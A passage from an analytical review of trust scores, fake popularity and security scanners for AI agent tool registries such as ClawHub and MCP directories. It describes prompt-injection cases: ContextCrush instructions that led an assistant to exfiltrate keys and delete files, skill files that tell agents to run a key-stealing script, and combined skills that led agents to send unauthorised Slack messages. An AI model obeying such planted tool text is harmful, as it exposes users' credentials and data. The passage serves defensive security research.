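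One clear advantage of TrendAI's study over the npm research is that it analysed obscure servers as well as popular ones, so popular servers didn't look worse merely because more people had examined them.

However, TrendAI gives no statistical test, and it appears to have left servers without flaws out of its averages for each star group, which could hide a real difference. If 10% of popular servers and 40% of servers without stars had flaws, with two flaws in each affected server, both groups would average two, even though a popular server would be only a quarter as likely to have any. Popular servers may also contain more code, in which case the same number of flaws would mean fewer per line.

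In one server with more than 100 stars, tools passed their input straight to `eval()`, a function that runs text as Python code. Anyone who could influence that input might be able to run their own program on the machine. Stars therefore don't guarantee that a server is safe, but TrendAI's averages don't show that stars are unrelated to safety.

### What hygiene checks do well

Hygiene checks are much better at finding ordinary problems quickly. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 65,175 skills that ClawHub listed in June would need about 10,900 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. A program takes seconds to check for a licence file or a recent change.

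In *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) used simple rules of this kind to clean up the listings from six MCP directories. They removed empty projects, unmodified copies, and repositories without working code. This eliminated more than half of the 16,950 server listings and left 8,401 projects (8,060 servers and 341 clients). The filter was right about 93.5% of the 500 entries they checked by hand, so even these crude rules would have helped users browsing those directories.

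Their figures on maintenance are less convincing. They report that 40.9% of the remaining servers had an update within 90 days and 21.9% had been idle for more than a year. But Anthropic released MCP only in November 2024, so a server idle for over a year would be older than the protocol. Their filter was also supposed to remove such projects. Perhaps some listings pointed to older repositories unrelated to MCP.

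Checks on dependencies are useful because they lead to a specific repair. At least half of the npm packages that Zahan and Williams studied had a known open vulnerability, and a database lookup can identify the flaw and often the version that fixes it. These checks matter most when many tools share a component. Guo and colleagues found that most MCP servers written in Java use Spring, a framework in which researchers found a serious flaw, SpringShell, in 2022. If another such flaw appeared, anyone with a list of each server's dependencies could tell, without reading any code, which servers to examine.

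Licence checks find legal problems. Without a licence, other people generally have no permission to copy or modify the code, however good it is. In the npm study, 31% of repositories scored 0 on this check.

Maintenance scores need more interpretation. In the same study, 86.7% of repositories scored 0 for maintenance, and *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites a similar figure of 75.9% for PyPI packages. Rejecting every package with a 0 would rule out most of both registries, including small libraries that are finished, so someone still has to judge whether a package needs updates.

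## How can badges and popularity figures be gamed?

Once a registry rewards projects for having a licence file, careless publishers have a reason to add one too, and a criminal can copy one in seconds. Most other inputs to a trust score have the same weakness, but some take far more effort to fake than others:

| Kind of signal | Examples | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared | Security policy, self-certified badge, list of co-authors | A few minutes of writing |
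| Counted | Stars, downloads, recorded usage | A small payment or a script |
| Inferred from an account's history | Age, followers, past contributions | Months of waiting, or somebody else's account |
| Earned through review | Changes that other developers approved, maintainer status | Useful work, or an accomplice |

To earn the OpenSSF Best Practices badge, which counts towards a Scorecard result, a project's members answer a questionnaire about how they work. Software verifies only some of the answers, and nobody has to check the rest before the badge appears. The answers are public, which discourages obvious lies.

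*Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes cruder tricks on GitHub. Some users display made-up achievement badges or falsely claim to belong to well-known organisations. Some projects credit famous developers as co-authors of changes they had no part in, and GitHub doesn't notify the people named. Others make trivial automatic changes to look maintained. Scorecard's Maintained check counts commits without judging whether they are useful, so such a project could do well on it. Cheng and colleagues drew their 392 labelled examples from earlier studies and security reports, so they can show that people use these tricks but not how often.

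### Six million suspected fake stars

GitHub users star a repository to bookmark it or show approval. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) counted suspected fakes among the 326 million stars in a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024.

StarScout, a program that detects suspected fake stars, looks for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never appears again. The other is a group of accounts that star the same repositories at about the same time, as they would if one merchant controlled them and had promised the stars by a certain date. StarScout flags a group if it includes at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, and each repository got stars from at least 25 of those accounts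 within 30 days. Such groups produced 4.93 million of the 6.0 million suspected fake stars.

An innocent person can match these patterns by opening an account, starring one project and losing interest. Merchants' accounts also appear to star famous projects as camouflage, so a project with some fake stars may not have bought any. He and colleagues therefore narrowed their list to repositories that got more than 50 suspected fake stars in a single month, if those made up most of that month's stars and more than 10% of the repository's total. That left 18,617 repositories and about 301,000 accounts.

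Nobody can prove from public data that someone paid for a particular star, so He and colleagues checked StarScout indirectly. StarScout flagged 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories on the narrowed list had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. This strongly suggests something was wrong with most of them, although a repository can disappear for reasons other than bought stars.

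Fake stars became more common from 2022 and surged in 2024. In July 2024, the worst month, one in six repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected fake-star campaign. Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month, so they mainly distort the apparent popularity of smaller projects.

Most of the campaigns probably promoted malware. He and colleagues couldn't read the deleted repositories, but many of their names suggested pirated Adobe software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, which are common bait. In a random sample of the surviving repositories that had neither reached GitHub's trending page nor appeared in a package registry, 31% were spam or phishing. AI projects were the largest group of surviving repositories that looked legitimate.

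*Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examined about 808,000 stars on 15 frameworks for building agents. The study flagged a star if at least two of three things were true: the account was no more than a week old, its profile was empty, or the project received at least 50 stars in the same hour. It flagged 27.7% of the stars for Langflow, 16.8% for AutoGPT, 5.9% for OpenAI's Agents SDK, and less than 5% for each of the other twelve frameworks.

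Zhang and colleagues call these stars anomalous but don't claim that anyone bought them. That caution is right, especially for AutoGPT, which gained 111,967 stars in April 2023 after demonstrations went viral. A genuine fan with an empty profile who starred it during a busy hour would count as anomalous. Langflow's stars are harder to explain. It gained only 117 in its busiest hour, and most of the flagged ones came from accounts created the same day. Zhang and colleagues suggest that news of IBM buying Langflow's parent company may have drawn new users, but they can't rule out a coordinated campaign.

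Even genuine stars are a poor guide to how much a tool is used. *ADK Arena* (2026) compares 51 frameworks and finds that Anthropic's had only 3,300 stars but 103.8 million downloads a month, the second-highest figure. Download counts can also mislead, because many downloads are automated. Tenable's *Download pumping* describes a test package that the security company published on npm, with no content that would interest users. Each new version still got about 136 downloads, which the company attributes largely to automated scanners, so a new tool with a few hundred downloads may have no users.

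### Do faked numbers attract real users?

A study by He and colleagues followed repositories month by month to test whether fake stars attract real ones. A 1% increase in real stars was followed by 0.36% more real stars the next month, while a 1% increase in fake stars was followed by only 0.07% more. After two months, a history of fake stars was associated with fewer real ones. That doesn't prove that buying stars backfires, since maintainers who buy them may also be more likely to neglect their projects.

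For an experiment in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) randomly picked 100 of 622 new Python packages in 2023 to receive extra stars. Acquaintances starred all 100, and Shen and Sood bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of them. The packages with only acquaintances' stars ended up with a median of 19 more stars than the untouched packages, and those with bought stars had 69 more. Shen and Sood found no detectable difference in downloads over the next five months. They also ran a script that downloaded 4,814 other packages 100 times each, which didn't lead to further downloads either.

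These interventions were small, as the ethics of experimenting on other people's projects required, and only 25 packages got bought stars. Shen and Sood warn that a larger or longer campaign might work.

Two tests on the ClawHub registry suggest that download counts can be gamed. Around January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly pushed the count for a harmless test skill above 4,000, and developers in seven countries installed it, The Stack reported. The registry didn't limit repeated downloads at the time. It did by March, but researchers at Silverfort, which sells identity security products, found an unprotected route around the limits. According to Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*, they added more than 20,000 downloads to a test skill, which made it first in its category. Users' agents then ran it about 3,900 times in six days. The skill was built to send each user's name and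 network domain to the researchers, and a criminal's version could have taken passwords. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within a day.

Neither test had a comparison group, and one user may account for many runs. Still, the difference from Shen and Sood's result makes sense, because 69 extra stars barely change where a package appears in search results, while 20,000 downloads put the skill at the top.

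Agents may be easier to fool than people. Silverfort's researchers asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. It chose their test skill, citing the skill's high score, which ClawHub calculates partly from downloads. This was a single trial, but Shen and Sood have the same worry. An agent that installs packages with little oversight may skip the close look that a human developer has good reasons to take before relying on a package.

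### Context7 and the reputation of publishers

A registry can make faking harder by scoring the publisher's history as well as the package. Context7, an MCP server run by the company Upstash, did this before its widely reported security flaw became public. It gives coding assistants up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Anyone can submit documentation, so a search may return both the official version and a stranger's copy.

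Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025) reports that the official documentation for Next.js, a popular web framework, and a copy from another account both had a benchmark score of 82.2. Context7 calculates this score by asking common questions of each source and having language models mark the answers, so an exact copy should score about the same as the original. The copy also had three more code samples and described itself as the most trustworthy source.

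Upstash therefore added a "source reputation" score. It depends on the age of the publisher's organisation, its number of repositories and their total stars, its followers and contributors, and, for documentation websites, how many other sites refer to them. Copied repositories get a lower score. In the example, the official source gets "High" and the copy gets "Low", so the assistant picks the official one. This is an improvement, but the score still depends partly on stars, which can be bought.

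On 18 February 2026, researchers at Noma Security, which sells security products for AI systems, disclosed a flaw in Context7 that they named ContextCrush. Context7 let library owners attach instructions for AI assistants and delivered them unfiltered. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that the researchers planted instructions in a test library. An assistant that looked up the library then searched the computer for files of passwords and keys, sent out their contents and deleted local files as a supposed clean-up. The researchers also warned that attackers could manipulate popularity rankings, trust scores and GitHub reputation to make a malicious library look credible.

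Upstash released a fix on 23 February that filters the instructions and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine does not mention any change to the reputation score or any evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. The magazine called the flaw critical, but the official record, NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), lists a medium rating of 6.4 out of 10 from the security firm VulnCheck.

Filtering was the more important repair because the danger came from the text that reached the agent, and a reputation score describes only the publisher. Context7 had about 50,000 stars and more than 8 million npm downloads. Even if all of them were genuine, users could not have detected the flaw from these figures, and the tool's popularity meant that a poisoned entry could reach more people.

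Criminals have faked a tool's development history. Straiker, another security company, found that a malware operation called SmartLoader had copied a legitimate MCP server for health data from Oura rings. The criminals created fake contributors and forks (copies that other developers supposedly made to work on) for their version, and got it listed in genuine MCP registries. The malicious version installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

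AI could also make it easier to build a convincing track record. CSO Online (2026) reported that the security company Socket had warned about AI agents that submit huge numbers of proposed changes to open-source projects. When maintainers accept some of these changes, the agent's account gains a record of contributions that an attacker could later exploit.

### Trust earned by real work

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it, and the project's maintainer eventually let them publish releases. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on other people's machines through their remote login service. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor the next month after noticing that logins took about half a second longer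 than usual.

Jia Tan's earlier contributions were real, so a score based on them would have described the work accurately, but it would not have revealed the intention behind it. Few people are likely to attempt a similar attack because it took more than two years, so a record of reviewed work is better evidence than a star count. But the record covers only the past, a limit that also matters when publishers alter skills after gaining users.

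He and colleagues found no evidence that anyone has used fake stars for social engineering of this kind.

### When does optimising for a score improve a tool?

Fraud creates false evidence, such as stars from fake accounts. Optimisation changes a tool or its listing to get a better score, and is usually honest and sometimes useful.

Rewriting a tool's description to raise its score can add both useful and useless text. *Why your MCP is probably scored below 70 on Glama*, a post by vdalhambra, gives the example of a tool that measures a stock's risk. An AI agent wrote the post on behalf of a developer of MCP servers. According to the post, rewriting the original description, "Calculate risk metrics for a stock", raised its Glama score from 45 to 88 out of 100. (These figures may be unreliable, because the post gives different weights from those Glama publishes.) The new description lists the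 measures the tool returns and the time periods it accepts, and it directs the model to another tool for predicting price direction. A model needs all of this to use the tool well. The new description also calls the metrics "institutional-grade", which adds no useful information.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to pick one tool from each pair of similar tools. Adding four kinds of praise to a tool's description raised its share of picks by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification helped only about as much as a single superlative, so an honest publisher gained little by being precise.

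Wang also tested the effect of praising tools that couldn't do the job, such as an email tool limited to 3 recipients when the task needed 120. The smaller model picked a tool whose limit was too low in 51% of trials with praise, compared with 16% without it. With the limits listed in separate fields and the sales text removed, the same model picked the capable tool in 88% of trials, compared with 49% when the limits were in prose next to praise for the weaker tool. The results are provisional, and larger models may do better, but the remedy would take registries little effort.

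A listing's position mattered even more than praise. When the two listings were identical, both models favoured the first by about 72 points. In an earlier, exploratory test, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second. Climbing a registry's ranking may therefore help or hurt a publisher, depending on which model is choosing.

One way to judge an optimisation is to ask whether the author would want it if no score existed. An author would still want the list of accepted time periods, but would have no reason to add "institutional-grade". Some changes can both improve a tool and distort its figures. In the listing for *TypeScript MCP Server Boilerplate*, Glama suggests that the server's author try it in the browser "to seed initial usage". The author may find and fix a fault this way, but the trial also counts towards the usage figure, and someone comparing new servers could mistake it for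 demand. This isn't fraud, because Glama invites it, and a few trials wouldn't matter for a server with thousands of users. But most servers and skills have hardly any users, so a few trials can make up the whole figure.

### Goodhart's law

A check stays useful even when people try to game it, as long as nobody can pass it without having the property it stands for. The usual statement of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is therefore too strong as a general rule. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them to control the economy.

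Glama doesn't allow users to install servers that lack a licence file, so publishers have a strong reason to add one. A publisher who owns the code and adds a licence only to satisfy Glama still gives everyone legal permission to use it. But once every server has a licence file, having one is no longer evidence that the developer is careful.

A star count doesn't show whether software has any property a user is likely to care about, because an account can star a repository without even opening the software. Shen and Sood suggest that platforms display Scorecard results instead because they are harder to fake. This is true of Scorecard's checks on code review, but much less true of its checks that only look for a file.

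A reproducible test, which anyone can run again to get the same result, comes closest to requiring the property itself. Suppose a registry tests the faulty currency converter by using it to convert 100 dollars to euros. The converter returns 111.11 instead of 90 and fails. The obvious way for its author to pass is to correct the division. But an author who knows the test in advance could write code that returns 90 for that one case, so the registry would have to vary the amounts and rates and keep some of them secret.

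## How reliably do scanners find dangerous tools?

Scanners inspect a tool's files, and buying stars doesn't change those. Suppose a criminal publishes a currency converter as a skill. It converts correctly, but in SKILL.md the criminal tells the agent to run a script called `backup.py` before each conversion, supposedly to save the user's settings. The script actually reads the user's login keys and sends them to the criminal's server. Whether a scanner catches this depends on how the scanner works.

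### Four ways to look for danger

The simplest scanners use pattern rules. Each rule describes text or code that often appears in attacks, such as the usual location of login keys, and the scanner flags any file that contains it. Pattern matching is fast. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner whose pattern and data-flow checks together took a median of 0.04 seconds per skill.

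A rule would catch `backup.py` if the script spelled out where the keys are, but the criminal could have the script assemble the location from fragments. Rules can also flag harmless text, because a guide that warns agents never to touch login keys has to mention them. Gandhi and colleagues' scanner therefore discards matches it identifies as prohibitions, examples of attacks or placeholder passwords.

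VirusTotal relies on malware reputation. Its antivirus engines mostly recognise code that resembles malware somebody has already analysed, and other services look up the web addresses in a skill's files. Xiong and Zhang point out that VirusTotal issues no verdict of its own, so a registry has to decide how to treat a file that only two engines flag. If the criminal wrote `backup.py` yesterday and set up the server this morning, there may be no record of either. Antivirus engines are even less likely to recognise an ordinary English instruction to an agent to email the keys to a stranger.

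Data-flow analysis follows information through a program. The scanner marks the places where information enters, such as a file or a web page, and the places where it could do harm, such as a network request or a shell command. It then traces each value through the variables and functions between them. In `backup.py`, it would follow the contents of the key file to the request that sends them out, whatever the criminal had named the variables. It can also trace text from a web page to a shell command, a path that may let the page's author choose what the user's computer runs.

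The analysis doesn't show whether the user wanted the transfer, since a legitimate backup program also reads files and sends them to a server. It also works only on code it can read. Gandhi and colleagues' version handles Python, JavaScript and shell scripts but misses code that a program constructs or downloads while running. Many skills contain no code, only instructions in English.

A language model can read a skill's instructions and code and check whether, for example, a currency converter has a reason to need login keys. In the scanner by Gandhi and colleagues, the model assesses who controls each action and whether the user has authorised it. It must quote any passage it flags. The model has no tools, so a malicious skill can't get it to run anything.

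But a skill can still contain text meant to talk the model out of a finding, such as a claim that a security team has approved the script. Gandhi and colleagues instruct their model to treat everything it reads as untrusted, but they haven't tested how well it resists text written to fool it. The model also skipped 34 of 1,587 skills because their instructions exceeded 120,000 characters. The scanner reports these omissions. Otherwise, a criminal could hide an attack by padding the file.

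A scanner's detection rate also depends on the model it uses. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard with five models. It caught 94.0% of malicious skills with GPT-5.4 but only 61.5% with GPT-OSS-120B.

### Why ClawHub's scanners rarely agree

Koc and colleagues compared what VirusTotal, the static scanner and SkillSpector found in 67,453 ClawHub skills in May 2026. They also compared these results with the registry's final verdicts. The registry rated 61.9% of the skills "clean", 37.8% "suspicious" and 0.3% (206 skills) "malicious".

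| Scanner | Share of all skills flagged | Share of "suspicious" skills flagged | Share of "malicious" skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static scanner | 6.6% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but in 81.9% of these cases only one did. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of all skills examined. For each pair of scanners, Koc and colleagues also divided the number of skills that both flagged by the number that at least one of them flagged. The highest result was 10.4%, for the static scanner and SkillSpector.

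That figure exaggerates the disagreement. SkillSpector flagged more than seven times as many skills as the static scanner, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill the static scanner did. It flagged 79% of them. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills with a single flag because it flags so many.

Still, a scanner that flags nearly half of all skills would match about half of another scanner's findings by chance. Koc and colleagues corrected for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that no pair of scanners scored above 0.082.

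The scanners disagree mainly because they look for different things. VirusTotal mostly looks for known malware in the files that come with a skill. SkillSpector looks at what the instructions could lead an agent to do and which powers the skill claims. VirusTotal might therefore be the only one to flag a password-stealing program bundled with bland instructions. SkillSpector gave its highest score, 100, to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, because the skill uses the login token of the user's desktop session. The registry rated the skill clean because it openly describes what it does. SkillSpector's flag was a fair warning about the access involved, and Koc and colleagues stress that such flags aren't accusations.

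The registry's verdicts can't show which scanner is right. They come from ClawScan, an automated review that used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of the skills and included the three scanners' results in its evidence. VirusTotal's high share of the "malicious" skills may therefore partly reflect ClawScan's reliance on VirusTotal's results. Koc and colleagues work for the OpenClaw Foundation, whose registry they studied, and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector. They acknowledge the verdicts' limits and present the work as a study of disagreement between scanners, which doesn't depend on the verdicts being correct.

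"Malicious" also covers more than attacks on the user. One skill got the label because it openly helps agents get past CAPTCHAs and other defences against bots. A registry may reasonably refuse to distribute such a tool, but an antivirus engine has little reason to flag it. In 50 of the 206 malicious cases, none of the three scanners had flagged the skill, and ClawScan relied on other evidence, such as the skill's origin and moderation history.

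### What human reviewers found

Xiong and Zhang had people check ClawHub's scanners. They began with 61,990 skills that had usable results from a language-model scanner, a static scanner and VirusTotal. They kept only those whose current files exactly matched an archive from March, so that the reviewers would see what the scanners had seen. That left 276 skills, and they sampled 180 of them.

Two reviewers labelled the sample independently, without seeing the scanners' results, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that 69 skills needed human review and 111 did not. A skill needed review if it raised a definite concern, for example about privacy or money, but not just because it had powerful abilities. The label doesn't mean that the skill's author was malicious.

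Xiong and Zhang then weighted the results to represent all 276 skills. Sensitivity is the share of skills needing review that a scanner flagged, and specificity is the share of skills not needing review that it passed. Precision is the share of flagged skills that needed review. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% (53–70%) | 81.28% (76–87%) | 67.40% (56–78%) |
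| Static scanner | 21.67% (17–27%) | 95.38% (92–99%) | 74.84% (57–92%) |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% (19–31%) | 84.54% (81–88%) | 50.74% (39–63%) |

The language model missed almost 40% of the skills that needed review, while VirusTotal missed 75% and the static scanner 78%. The rates imply that about 39% of all skills in the pool needed review, compared with 51% of those VirusTotal flagged, so its flags were only somewhat more accurate than picking skills at random. The comparison is a little unfair to VirusTotal, which searches for malware and isn't meant to judge whether a skill explains its use of private data.

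Even together, the three scanners missed many skills that needed review. These made up a weighted 24.16% of the skills that none of the scanners flagged, or about 37 of 154.

These rates apply to the 276 skills, not the whole registry. The pool contains only skills that hadn't changed since March, and another pair of reviewers might have set a different threshold for concern. But of the two ClawHub studies, only this study compares the scanners with human judgement.

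### Tests with known attacks

Researchers can also run a scanner on a benchmark, a set of skills already known to be malicious or harmless, and see which ones it flags. Two benchmarks with similar names give very different results. *MalSkillBench* (2026) contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) includes a harder test that uses skills from collections left out of its own detector's training data.

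| Scanner | Benchmark | Malicious skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | MalSkillBench | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | MalSkillBench | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Cisco, with a language model | MalSkillBench | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Sentry, full mode | MalSkillBench | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| SkillSpector, static mode | MaliciousSkillBench | 0% | 0.6% |
| Cisco, local mode | MaliciousSkillBench | 2.5% | 1.1% |
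| SkillFortify, offline | MaliciousSkillBench | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Trained word-frequency detector | MaliciousSkillBench | 95.6% | 62.4% |

Every scanner in the table either misses most of the malicious skills or flags at least a fifth of the harmless ones. *MalSkillBench* gives a convincing explanation, which is that the harmful step in a malicious skill often looks like an ordinary requirement, such as installing a helper program first. Scanners that flag only explicit signs of attack miss such steps, while scanners that treat them as suspicious also flag harmless skills that need a helper program.

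Users therefore learn little from a scanner's name unless they also know its settings. Cisco's scanner caught 92.7% of malicious skills in one test and 2.5% in the other. SkillSpector caught none in its static mode but an average of 88.2% when Zhao and colleagues ran it with language models. The benchmarks also differ, so the language models may not explain the whole gap. In a small third test, reported in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 10 of 65 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 13 harmless ones.

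A scanner can also look better if its developers have contributed to the test. One collection in MaliciousSkillBench is related to SkillFortify's own benchmark. Without that collection, SkillFortify's macro-F1 (an overall score where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.349 to 0.254.

Less is known about scanners for MCP servers. Chen, An and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking MCP Security* that much of what people believe about the security of these servers comes from running scanners on a few cases, although nobody has established how reliable the scanners are. They assembled a large collection, MCPZoo, so that researchers could study the question on running servers.

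*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) shows how a scanner can miss attacks by examining only part of a server. The researchers wrote a program that builds complete servers from harmless and malicious components, and used it to produce 120 malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack. One scanner, mcp-scan, caught four, all with malicious instructions in their tool descriptions. It was designed to examine descriptions and the flow of information between tools, and it examined little else.

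AI-Infra-Guard, which had a language model read the source code and configuration, did better. It caught all ten servers with malicious start-up code, but only four of the ten with poisoned descriptions and two of the ten whose tools returned misleading output. Each scan took about ten minutes and cost about $0.50, so scanning all 8,060 servers that Guo and colleagues counted would cost about $4,000, which a large registry could easily afford.

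Scanning can itself be risky. mcp-scan has to start a server to read its tool descriptions, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes.

The 120 servers reuse a small set of malicious components, including only seven pieces of start-up code, so they represent far fewer than 120 separate attacks. The test included no harmless servers, so it can't measure how often either scanner raises false alarms. It also dates from September 2025, and Snyk Agent Scan has replaced mcp-scan. The newer scanner caught 28.7% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench.

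In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a test that included harmless cases. They took real MCP servers, wrote sabotaged versions of them, and recorded what happened when an agent used each server. They then ran Cisco's mcp-scanner, which is separate from Cisco's skill scanner, on the servers' lists of tools. They used it offline with its ten sets of pattern rules and no language model.

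The scanner was no better than chance at identifying sessions in which an attack took effect. It flagged 15.9% of those 731 sessions and 16.3% of the 1,140 others.

The false-alarm rate is probably overstated, though, because the other sessions include some in which the server was sabotaged but the agent never called the dangerous tool. A scanner that flags such a server before installation is right, but this test counts the flag as a mistake. This problem doesn't affect the low sensitivity figure.

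King and colleagues give two reasons why scanners missed sabotaged versions of servers. Of the 82 sabotaged versions, 52 changed only what the server did and left its list of tools identical, so no scanner could have found them from the list. Many of the others used a familiar trick in new words. Cisco's rule for coercive descriptions looks for set phrases such as "tool will not work unless", and it missed a description that told the agent to read the user's login key first for "compliance".

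These results don't show how Cisco's scanner performs when it also uses a language model. King and colleagues compared the scanner with their own detectors, which examine the record of a session after it ends and caught 73% to 98% of the same attacks.

### Finding first, checking afterwards

Two scanners described in October 2026 are designed to reduce false alarms without missing more attacks. In the one by Gandhi and colleagues, pattern rules, data-flow analysis and a language model each flag possible problems independently, and none of them can declare a skill safe. Another call to a language model then checks every flagged problem against the skill's files.

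To confirm a candidate, the checker must establish three things. The skill must actually carry out the suspicious behaviour, not just quote it as an example. Somebody other than the user must be able to influence that behaviour, for instance through a web page the skill reads. The result must go beyond what the user authorised, such as sending data to a recipient the user didn't choose. The checker must quote evidence for each point, and a program discards any quotation it can't find in the files.

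Some older scanners work in the opposite order, first using rules that take little compute to dismiss skills that look safe, then sending only the rest to a language model. Gandhi and colleagues studied two such scanners, AgentSkillsScanner and SkillSieve, and found that more than 97% of the bad skills they missed had been dismissed before a model read them.

Gandhi and colleagues measured what each stage contributes, using 390 bad skills and 166 harmless ones from SkillTrustBench, a public benchmark.

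| Stages in use | Bad skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules and data-flow analysis | 68.2% | 27.7% |
| Language-model review | 94.2% | 6.9% |
| Both | 96.5% | 33.5% |
| Language-model review, then checking | 95.8% | 4.6% |
| Both, then checking | 96.0% | 4.6% |

Checking reduced the false-alarm rate from 33.5% to 4.6% with almost no loss of sensitivity. But most of the initial false alarms came from the rules and data-flow analysis. The language model alone, the simplest good alternative, had a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, so the full scanner wrongly flagged only about four fewer skills. On this benchmark, the rules and data-flow analysis added almost nothing once a model had reviewed and checked each skill.

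They were more useful on real skills. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from 75 of the most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. The scanner reported 59 problems, and three outside analysts confirmed 53 of them. Rules and data-flow analysis had found 16 of the 53. None of the affected skills appeared malicious, and the analysts rated 41 of the confirmed problems as low severity. In one of the more typical cases, a skill told the agent to treat a GitHub issue as its specification and work without asking for approval, so anyone who could write an issue could influence what the agent did.

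The number of problems the scanner missed is less certain. The analysts searched 52 skills by hand and found nine problems, eight of which the scanner had caught. All 52 skills came from repositories where the scanner had already found something.

Gandhi and colleagues also tested their scanner on 1,000 skills from MalSkillBench. It caught 91.0% of the malicious ones and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones, far better than the scanners in the earlier table did on the full benchmark. Others assembled these test cases, but a developer can still tune a scanner to a public benchmark.

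### Reading text and code together

Zhao and colleagues address attacks that can't be detected from the instructions or the code alone. They describe a skill for editing presentations that works much like the malicious converter. Its instructions tell the agent always to run a backup script on the finished file, which sounds routine. The script uploads any file it receives to an outside server, which could also be legitimate. Only the two together show that the skill uploads every presentation the user edits.

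The scanner uses a language model to translate each relevant instruction into a simple program statement, such as "read this file" or "send this value to that address". It links these statements to the code in the skill's scripts and traces information through both. Fixed rules, rather than the model, then make most of the decisions. On 400 instructions that people had annotated, the translation was fully correct for 92.5% to 94.5%, depending on the model.

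Zhao and colleagues compared their scanner with seven others on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. They assembled this benchmark from two earlier collections and popular ClawHub skills. On average across five language models, their scanner caught 95.2% of the malicious skills and classified 85.6% of all the skills correctly. Those figures imply that it also flagged about 24% of the harmless ones.

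The new scanner's closest rival, AI-Infra-Guard, was right 83.1% of the time, but the difference comes from one weak model, GPT-OSS-120B. Without that model, AI-Infra-Guard averages 86.4% and the new scanner 85.9%. The new scanner's clearer advantages are that it depends less on the choice of model and processes about a quarter as much text.

The scanner also flagged 2,473 of 66,157 skills from ClawHub. Zhao and colleagues ran the flagged skills, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed that 627, about a quarter, were malicious. If the scanner had flagged ClawHub's harmless skills at the benchmark's rate of 24%, it would have produced more than 15,000 false alarms. The harmless skills in the benchmark were probably harder to judge than most, perhaps because widely installed skills do more. A false-alarm rate from one set of skills may therefore be badly wrong for another.

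Two publishers were responsible for 88% of the confirmed malicious skills, so a scanner that recognised their habits could find hundreds of them and still miss an attack by anyone else. One of MaliciousSkillBench's tests guards against a similar problem, where a scanner does well only because the test data resembles its training data. According to *SkillScreen* (2026), the benchmark sorts its malicious skills into 4,575 families by structure, and this test keeps each family entirely in either the training data or the test data.

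*SkillScreen* presents a narrower scanner that reads only a skill's Markdown instructions and sends those with high scores to a human reviewer. The scanner can catch an instruction to run a harmful setup step, but it isn't meant to find behaviour that exists only in a bundled script.

A language model may also do better if it reads less. The method in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* picks out passages of a skill and has a model judge only those. It caught 109 of 131 skills that reviewers confirmed as malicious, while a model that read each skill in full caught 81. Its advantage was greatest for disguised attacks. The 22 it missed, all caught by the full reading, were mostly installers that hide a command in encoded text. The 131 skills include only those that at least one of the two methods caught, so the figures don't show how many attacks both missed.

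### Skills that are dangerous only together

All of these tests examine one skill or server at a time. Gandhi and colleagues also built a module that looks for dangerous combinations, and it found two among the 1,587 popular skills. In one, the first skill retrieves old conversations and the second, by a different author, sends messages on Slack. Each works as intended, but if an old conversation contains text that an attacker planted on a web page, retrieving it can lead the agent to send private information to the attacker through Slack.

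Gandhi and colleagues tried this attack with fake data on two agents that had permission to run shell commands. The agent using GPT-5.2 sent an unauthorised message in 2 of 12 runs, and the one using GLM-5 did so in 7 of 12. The scanner had reported no problem in either skill when it examined them separately.

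## Does the code do what the description says?

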